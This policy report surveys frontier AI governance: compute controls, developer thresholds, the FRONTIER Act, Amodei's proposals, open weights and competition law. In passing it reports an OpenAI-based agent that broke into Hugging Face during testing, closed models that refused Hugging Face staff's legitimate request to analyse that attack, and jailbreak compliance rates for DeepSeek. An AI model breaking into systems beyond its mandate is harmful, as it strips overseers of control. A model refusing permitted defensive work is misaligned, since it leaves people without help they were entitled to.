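Regulators can detect compute through the data center itself and through chip orders, which leave a record well before training starts. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and a requirement that cloud companies report very large training jobs. They also consider software that would let an inspector see what kind of work a data center is doing without exposing customers' data.

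Computing power is also excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold it from particular customers. US export controls already rely on this. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers that officials had approved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that approvals covered nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May. No government could decide buyer by buyer who gets to use an algorithm. But some customers find ways around the controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, and the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in November. Chinese developers had also been renting time on restricted chips in data centers abroad, and the department issued a new rule that month to address this.

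Compute can also be measured, because operations are easy to count. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips would need almost four months to perform 10^26 operations, even if every chip ran at peak speed without a break. At a quarter of peak speed, a typical rate for training, it would need about 15 months. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, and how long it has had them, can therefore rule out a run of that size without seeing any code. There is no comparable way to measure how good a company's algorithms are.

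Finally, a few companies dominate the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. New suppliers at any of these stages would need many years to catch up. A rule that these companies follow can therefore affect almost every frontier developer, even those in countries that would never adopt it.

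Sastry and colleagues say these properties could help governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. In their more drastic ideas for enforcement, manufacturers could limit how many chips a customer can connect together, build in a way to disable chips remotely, or design them so that a risky training run needs the consent of several parties. Some of these ideas still need basic research, and the 19 co-authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, disagree about which would be desirable. They warn that such controls could expose private and commercial information and concentrate power, so they recommend limiting them to industrial-scale computing.

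### Inspecting developers instead of users

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that more than a billion people regularly use the company's products. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American companies building frontier systems at five to ten. Most of these companies run their best models on servers they control, so if an inspector persuades one of them to add a safeguard, it applies to all of that company's customers at once. To get the same result by regulating use, a regulator would have to supervise hospitals, banks, schools and private individuals, most of whom know little about how the model works.

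Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use also burden developers, because every business that adopts AI then has to pay for compliance, which discourages adoption and shrinks the developers' market. They think this burden can exceed that of regulating models directly, and give the EU AI Act as an example.

Some dangers arise before a model has any users. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A rule about customers would not have applied. As companies use their own models more in research, the danger from unreleased models may become the most persuasive argument for regulating producers.

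With few developers, a government can also examine each model closely. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026 by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30 more. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations between February 2025 and the start of 2027, or roughly 16 a year. Two teams could review that many at 30 days each, and three could do so if every review took 60 days. Reviews of major updates to existing models would add to the work, but a government could still hire enough people for it.

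It is uncertain whether the government would hire the staff to test frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make developers submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. Under the proposal, as under the Gottheimer bill, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. Because there are only about five frontier labs, the institute thinks government testing could be quicker to set up than a new industry of private assessors. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a bill to give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 was still waiting for a House vote in late November.

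Embedded evaluators depend even more on there being few developers. These are outside experts who work inside a company for long periods, with access close to an employee's. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the version Amodei favours, in which they could use the company's offices and systems, read its internal risk assessments and publish their findings, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. Few people have the skills to do this, and a company whose research methods are worth billions will admit only a few of them.

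Even a willing company finds it difficult to give evaluators full access. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them all the access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. A law could require more access, but it would have to specify what evaluators can see, since "employee-like" access could mean that of an engineer who can read the training code or that of a salesman who can't.

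### Compute thresholds and entity thresholds

A law that regulates only the leading developers needs a test for who they are. A compute threshold covers developers that use more than a set amount of compute to train a model. An entity threshold covers companies above a set size, usually measured by revenue or spending on AI.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. By the conversion used earlier for the cost of a training run, these thresholds correspond to about $25 million and $250 million of pretraining, so the European rule affects many developers that the Californian one doesn't.

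| Law or bill | Test based on the model | Test based on the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Utah HB 286 (failed in 2026) | More than 10^26 training operations | Heaviest duties from $500 million in annual revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (pending) | Training cost above $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
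| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (pending) | More than 10^26 training operations | Heavier duties at two levels of revenue and AI spending |

A compute threshold is useful because a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, when nobody can yet know what the model will be able to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law may use a rough stand-in for danger, but they argue that training compute is becoming a worse one.

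Their main example is California's SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. That same month OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. It did much better at mathematics and programming than other models of the time. The smaller o1-mini, which was almost certainly below the threshold, outperformed many frontier models at both. These models also do better with more time to think, so part of their capability comes from compute used after training, which a training threshold doesn't count.

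Counting the compute used to train a model is also difficult. It is unclear whether the total should include the compute that generated synthetic training data, or a section of the run that failed and had to be restarted. If a model keeps learning after release, every answer it gives might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could settle such questions, but that states would settle them differently, companies would design training to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would respond with intrusive audits that do nothing for safety. This qualifies the claim that compute is quantifiable. An inspector can easily calculate the most computation a group of chips could have done, but how much of it belongs to a particular model depends on how training compute is defined.

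Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage on something like a company's total annual spending on AI research or on compute. American law already supervises banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too fast for rules about each product. A company-level threshold would also suit risks that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging safety systems. And it would help regulators learn how serious the risks are before a clearly dangerous model appears, which Ball and Ramakrishnan see as the main purpose of regulation for now.

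I find this convincing for the biggest developers. Their spending is easier to audit and much harder to disguise than their training compute, and it would no longer matter whether a model used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations. But a company's size is an even more indirect sign of danger than compute. A company could produce a dangerous model cheaply, by a clever method or by learning from someone else's model, and an entity threshold would exempt it until it grew. Most recent American proposals combine the two kinds of test. This limits the burden on small firms, but the heavier duties then apply only to developers that meet both.

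The details of a threshold can determine which incidents a law covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a direct response to the Hugging Face breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous system. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach came from an unreleased model in such a test.

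### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most detailed attempt to combine the two approaches is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. Whether a developer falls into one of the two higher tiers depends on the revenue and AI spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

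| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register with the government; report regularly on risks from internal use |
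| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside verifier, which must report at least every six months |

Based on the figures earlier in this report, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly be in the top tier. Google and Meta would easily pass the revenue test because the bill counts affiliates. Z.ai, with $216 million of research compute, would probably be in the bottom tier, if it has used enough compute to be covered. Scrutiny would therefore depend on how much a company spends, even when a developer that spends less is only months behind.

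The verifiers would have the most difficult job, which is to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. There is no agreed method for comparing an expected gain in, say, medical research with a small chance of a disaster. A verifier would probably look for gaps in the precautions and leave the comparison vague.

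The verifiers would also have very few customers. If only five companies need one, a verifier might hesitate to write a harsh report because losing a single contract could seriously hurt its business. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest, licences that the government can revoke and an annual study of the verifiers' independence. Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar system of outside evaluation in its June policy framework. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would rate evaluators and assign them, to keep companies from shopping for a lenient one. Assignment seems the better protection, because it takes the choice away from the paying company.

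The bill's strongest power, which is separate from the tiers, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only if the Secretary makes a new finding of risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

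The bill has not become law. In September Obernolte hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised version, which would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The original, aimed at laws such as SB 53, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The full text of the revision was still unpublished on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 lapses, and Democrats will then control both chambers. They could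 pass a stricter bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool response from the White House.

### The June executive order and Amodei's proposals

Until Congress acts, federal testing before release is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly bars using the framework to require licences or advance approval. Having few developers helps here too, since officials can reach an understanding with each of five companies directly. But a company that expects a bad result, or is in a hurry, can decline. Gottheimer's bill would remove that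 option. He argues that private testers couldn't do the job instead because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

Amodei has pressed for mandatory rules since the order came out. In June, he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation moves slowly compared with AI. He wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

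His essay of November 30 outlines a law with five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describe in detail:

- Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and could block unsafe ones.
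- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of a model that passes a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, already covers some of this. The waiting period and the capability limits would be new, and they depend most on there being few developers. A company that waits 90 days loses ground to any rival that doesn't. If only a few companies are near the frontier, a government can hold them all to the same schedule and check that they keep to it. Amodei also suggests limited exemptions from antitrust law so that companies can coordinate on safety, although competition authorities would normally try to stop leading firms from agreeing to slow down. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states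 can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Anthropic has adopted some of these measures itself. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new model in capabilities research. These steps show that a leading developer can bear a short delay, but they provide little evidence about a 90-day wait or about companies that don't want to wait.

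Critics who think the dangers are greater find the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligent AI rather than slow its development, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Thezvi supports the proposals but doubts that reports and audits will do much, because a company can follow the wording of a rule without taking it seriously. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own. His objection is a better reason to support embedded evaluators and the power to block a model than to abandon the approach, because evaluators inside a company can compare what it files with what it does.

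### Relying on few and identifiable producers

Supporters concede that this approach works only while the producers are few and easy to find. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware needed for a given capability, that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and that controls create an incentive to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. They would also exempt small-scale computing to protect privacy, so their controls would not cover any capability that needed little enough compute.

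Ball and Ramakrishnan also foresee the opposite problem, that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary developers, and a regulator with a small staff will spend its time on them. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting officials raise its compute and spending thresholds. They must consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency when they do, but they couldn't lower a threshold if a cheaper model turned out to be dangerous. This already matters because most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

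A developer can also make its model impossible to supervise by publishing the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new report on the model and its risks at or before release. After release, an emergency order could affect only the copies on the company's own servers.

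## The case for publishing model weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model or for what. Supporters of open release see this as the main benefit. They argue that because five to eight companies make all the leading models, everyone else needs a supplier's permission to use one, and the supplier can raise its price, refuse some requests, change the model or withdraw it. People who have the weights can keep running, studying and adapting the same model, whatever its developer decides later.

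Open weights proved useful to Hugging Face in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that safeguards on the leading closed models blocked requests from Hugging Face staff for help analysing the attack. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that they could run on their own servers.

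### The open letter of July 2026

That same month, press reports suggested that some American officials wanted to stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 22 the Little Tech Association, a group of more than 200 startups, wrote to the White House science adviser and the Commerce Secretary to object. The group argued that restrictions could create a monopoly among the AI giants, according to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

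Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a second letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also expect open weights to increase competition among model developers, cloud companies and application makers, and to let customers keep their data and improvements to themselves and avoid depending on one provider.

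The letter's most contentious argument is about security. The signatories concede that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine. In their view, a few closed models are single points of failure that someone could breach or misuse without the public knowing. They ask the government to widen access to compute, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

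Reports of who signed differ because the list kept growing. It began with 25 names, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On August 2, the programmer Simon Willison counted 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development*. A day later, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270, including Amazon and SpaceX. By then four of the five American companies with the most computing power had signed, and Anthropic had not.

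Signing the letter did not commit anyone to publish anything. OpenAI and Google still keep their best weights private, and both can oppose a ban on other companies' open models without giving up any of their own business. Fortune (2026) reports that on July 23, the day before the letter came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but avoided saying outright that he opposed a ban.

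On July 27, Amodei explained on Anthropic's website why he had refused to sign the letter. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals or hostile governments. He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customer control, but disagreed with its claims about safety.

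### What competing hosts charge

A closed model has one owner, who sets the price. Any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. We can check this with two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. TokenMonopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* compares what 22 hosts of the older Kimi K2.6 would charge a customer who sends 150 million tokens and gets 30 million back each month. For the newer model, we can calculate the bill for the same workload from the host prices in Merge's *Kimi K3*.

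| Host | Kimi K2.6, monthly bill | Kimi K3, monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (the developer) | $263 | $900 |
| Baseten | $263 | $900 |
| Fireworks AI | $263 | $900 |
| Novita AI | $222 | $900 |
| Together AI | $315 | $900 |
| Cheapest host listed | $204 (Io Net) | $414 (Makora) |

Competition lowered the price of K2.6. Eleven hosts undercut Moonshot, and the cheapest charged an average of $1.14 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the computing cost at $0.73 to $0.94 per million on Nvidia's H200 chips, for a large company that owns them. The margin looks thin, though the comparison is rough because the price and cost figures assume different mixes of input and output.

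Novita and Together both sold K3 at exactly Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, although Novita had undercut Moonshot on the older model and Together had charged more. Apart from Makora, the cheapest host in Merge's list charged only 10% less than Moonshot for K3.

The most likely reason is the licence. Willison (2026) quotes a clause that applies to companies that sell access to models and, together with their affiliates, have more than $20 million in yearly revenue. They need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The agreements are private, so outsiders cannot confirm that they fix prices. Scarce hardware may also contribute. K3 needs more chips than K2.6, and in late October Artificial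 Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* tracked only 11 hosts for it.

The price gap between open and closed models depends on which models are compared. Assuming nine input tokens for every output token, the investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 90% less. GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's best model by then, so his figures compare open models with a closed one of a similar or earlier generation. Customers who want the best models still pay much more than it costs to serve them, as Anthropic's margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026 shows.

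Supporters of open weights could answer that the margin predates serious competition from open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's celebrated R1, released in January 2025, for valuable work. They think K3 and GLM-5.3, both released in summer 2026, can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, and they report that competition for users has since intensified. Margins for the second half of 2026 will be a better test of how open models affect profits.

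### Running, modifying and producing a model

Publishing a model's weights lets other people run and modify it, but does little to help them produce the next model.

Running a leading open-weight model takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI's paper *Kimi K3* puts the model at 2.8 trillion weights. Most are stored in four bits each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes, and the published files total 1.56 terabytes. Nearly every layer has 896 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token, so only about 104 billion weights are active at a time. This saves computation, but the chips must still hold every expert in memory because the next token may need different ones.

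Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to store K3. The cloud company Spheron (2026) uses 32, which leaves about 1,000 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to a widely used program for running models, calls for at least one server with eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and for several such servers under heavy traffic. In November Spheron rented out eight of the similar B300 at a spot price of $53.92 an hour, or about $472,000 a year. Spot prices are low because the owner can reclaim the machines at short notice.

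Renting the server costs about $39,000 a month, 43 times Moonshot's bill for the workload in the table. A customer would have to process nearly eight billion tokens a month, on a server that could keep up, before renting became cheaper than paying per token. Discounts for repeated prompts and the salaries of staff who maintain the server would raise that number. A hospital or bank with confidential data might accept the expense, but most customers will choose a host, and their independence will consist of being able to switch to another. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, similarly argues that the obstacle to running open models in-house is having the skills, since no one's permission is needed.

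Modification is the most widespread use of open weights. A developer can continue training a published model on legal documents, or on a language that the original handles badly. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Alibaba's Qwen series. Governments also modify open models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists six national projects that started wholly or partly from Mistral's models, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. Some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models.

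Building a successor to K3 would require material that Moonshot didn't publish. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Chinese open-weight developers generally withhold their training data, data preparation methods and training code. Other developers can learn something from the architecture, which the weights reveal. They can also train their own models on a published model's outputs, though some suppliers forbid it. Databricks, for example, hosts Kimi models but bars its customers from using them to build a competing system. Even with the data, methods and code, a newcomer would still need the billions of dollars a year that the leaders spend on experiments.

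So open release gives customers many more hosts to choose from but hardly any more producers. A company that adapts K3 controls its own version, but it has to wait for Moonshot or someone else to publish a better model to start from.

### Why developers publish, and what happens if they stop

Publishing weights gives away the result of expensive training, so each publisher needs a reason. Nvidia publishes models because every organisation that runs its own model needs chips, and Nvidia would rather sell to thousands of such customers than depend on a few huge ones. Microsoft, which rents out servers, and Dell, which sells them, gain in the same way.

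Developers that trail the leaders publish model weights to win users. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies gave up revenue in return for trust, brand recognition and worldwide adoption. Meta's Llama models served a similar purpose. Publishing also undercuts the leaders, because a free alternative makes it harder for them to charge for ordinary work.

Governments have their own reasons to support publishing weights. The July letter is largely an appeal to American leadership, and the Manhattan Institute argues that whoever supplies open models shapes what startups, universities and foreign governments build on them. Chinese officials benefited from that influence for years, but in October 2026 they proposed export licences for the weights of the largest and best Chinese models. Open-source exports might get automatic approval, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs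 to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The commercial motive to publish weights weakens as a developer catches up and has something worth selling. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a summary of a post from May 2026, reports that Meta had stopped publishing its newest models and that Kimi and Mistral had added restrictive licence terms. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had introduced its latest Qwen flagship without weights. The leading American developers don't publish even their old models, and the Manhattan Institute thinks this is partly because they fear that rivals would distil them. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on every side has taken over the debate. He has a point, and judging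 by that self-interest, the next to publish will probably be a developer that is behind and wants customers.

If developers stopped releasing weights tomorrow, existing users would lose nothing at first. Nobody could switch off their copies, whereas a company can retire a closed model that its customers rely on. But users' copies would become outdated. Moonshot, for example, had replaced the three-month-old K3 with K3.1 Pro by the end of October. The national projects that started from Meta's or Mistral's models would have to find another base or make do with an old one. They could turn to a Chinese model, but the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that relying on one uncritically would just replace one dependency with another.

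The Manhattan Institute proposes a way to make releases more dependable. The leading American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute would require each company that used the exemption to commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent tests. It admits that only a narrow range of models would be good enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the company's trade secrets. A company could also skip the exemption and publish nothing. Still, this is one of the few proposals that doesn't depend on developers continuing to find publication profitable.

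### Last year's frontier as a limit on prices

People who favour publication reply to the points above that it doesn't need to create new producers, because a model some months behind the best is enough to restrain the companies that make the best. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the top open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't see in advance. The difference suggests that some open models owe part of their scores to training for well-known tests.

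Suppose an open model does a job for $1, and a customer would pay 50 cents more for a closed model that does it better. The closed supplier can't charge more than $1.50, even if it has no direct rival. As open models improve, the 50-cent premium shrinks and the maximum price falls. This limit doesn't apply to jobs that only the best model can do.

K3 is close to closed models on some tasks and behind them on others. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Moonshot reports 88.3 for K3, 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4, Fable 5 scored 28.6 and Sol scored 32.3. A company that needs routine programming therefore has little reason to pay a large premium for a closed model, but a physics laboratory may have to. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI*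 (2026) describes organisations that already use open models for simpler or less sensitive tasks and closed models for the rest.

This argument holds up well for price, as long as releases continue, but it is weaker for dependence on suppliers. Old weights protect a business that a supplier cuts off, because it can carry on with a slightly worse model. They help much less where being a few months behind is itself dangerous, such as when defending a network against attackers who have a newer model.

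### One release cannot be undone

The safety objection starts from the admission in the July letter. The developer of a closed model can respond to misuse by blocking accounts, adding a filter or taking the model offline. Amodei argues that the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this, and can hardly even see what people are using the model for. The Centre for Future Generations notes that removing a model's safeguards takes little money or skill, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models. Each developer decides alone whether to release a model's weights, with no shared standard.

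Some of the harm has already happened. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that offenders prefer open models for making images of child sexual abuse because they can run them offline, where no company can moderate what they do. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

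Defenders of open release reply first that closed models aren't safe either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a closed developer. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure. Some evidence supports this for models that users haven't modified. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for American reference models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Careful training therefore matters a good deal, though users can undo it by retraining the weights.

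Another reply is that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. The programmer antirez points out that volunteers who maintain open-source software often can't get into the programmes through which companies share their best models for security work, so they miss bugs they could have found. Attackers can retrain open models or find a way into the closed ones. Hugging Face's trouble with closed models' safeguards fits his argument.

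Amodei doesn't accept that this holds everywhere, and he gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with ordinary materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even if all goes well. Defence is easier in software, where a known flaw can be repaired in days, at least if someone maintains the software. Whether openness helps defenders probably depends on how fast they can act, so a general claim in either direction is hard to support.

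The time lag between closed and open models also offers some protection. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models are about six months ahead, so society gets a warning and a chance to prepare before an open model reaches the same capability. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity skill is close to that. Z.ai similarly warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. Months are enough to patch software but far too few to develop and stockpile a vaccine, and the warning helps only defenders who can use the closed model or hear from those who do.

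Many people on both sides now favour testing models before release, which avoids a ruling for or against openness in general. Amodei would apply his proposed mandatory tests to capable open models as well as closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of access, set by a risk assessment, rather than a choice between full release and none. The Manhattan Institute's release schedule would have the same condition.

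An open model needs a harder test than a closed one. Some users will remove its safeguards and retrain it for dangerous tasks, so testers would have to try both and allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Brookings warns that American rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and leave other countries to lead in open models. This test would be harder for open models to pass, but small and specialised ones would still pass, because even without safeguards and after retraining they would not be capable enough to fail.

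## The case for competition law, utility rules and public computing

Even if developers kept publishing weights a few months behind the frontier, the same five to eight companies would make every leading model. Some writers see this oligopoly as the problem to solve. They think it does harm whether or not any model is dangerous, and that governments already have tools to deal with it, developed for railroads, telephone networks and banks.

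The law professors Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, warn that monopoly and oligopoly can distort markets, discourage investment, slow innovation, hurt users and weaken national security. Vipra and Korinek add that if banks, hospitals and courts all rely on one model, a single fault can affect them all at once. They also think the makers of such general models may end up competing for the whole economy rather than one market. Anthropic seems to agree. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company estimates its potential market at $30 trillion.

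The evidence for these harms is uneven. Anthropic's high margin fits the prediction of higher prices, but the shortage of chips may explain it. Dependence on suppliers is easier to document. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the controls lasted 18 days. Political influence is harder to measure, though Amodei, who has some of it, has spoken of his discomfort at how power in the industry became concentrated "overnight" and by accident (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

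### Scrutiny of mergers and partnerships

Competition authorities usually examine a merger before it closes. The big cloud companies took stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and signed supply contracts with them instead of buying them. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, ordered five companies to explain what those contracts contained. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents the FTC staff's findings.

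By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity and a share of revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, which the staff call circular spending. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and gets $3 billion back in fees, it has paid for most of its stake with computing time.

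The staff worried that a cloud company might keep scarce chips from developers other than its partner, and that contracts and technical differences make it costly for a developer to switch providers. A cloud company can also see its partner's finances, customer usage and some of its methods while building rival models.

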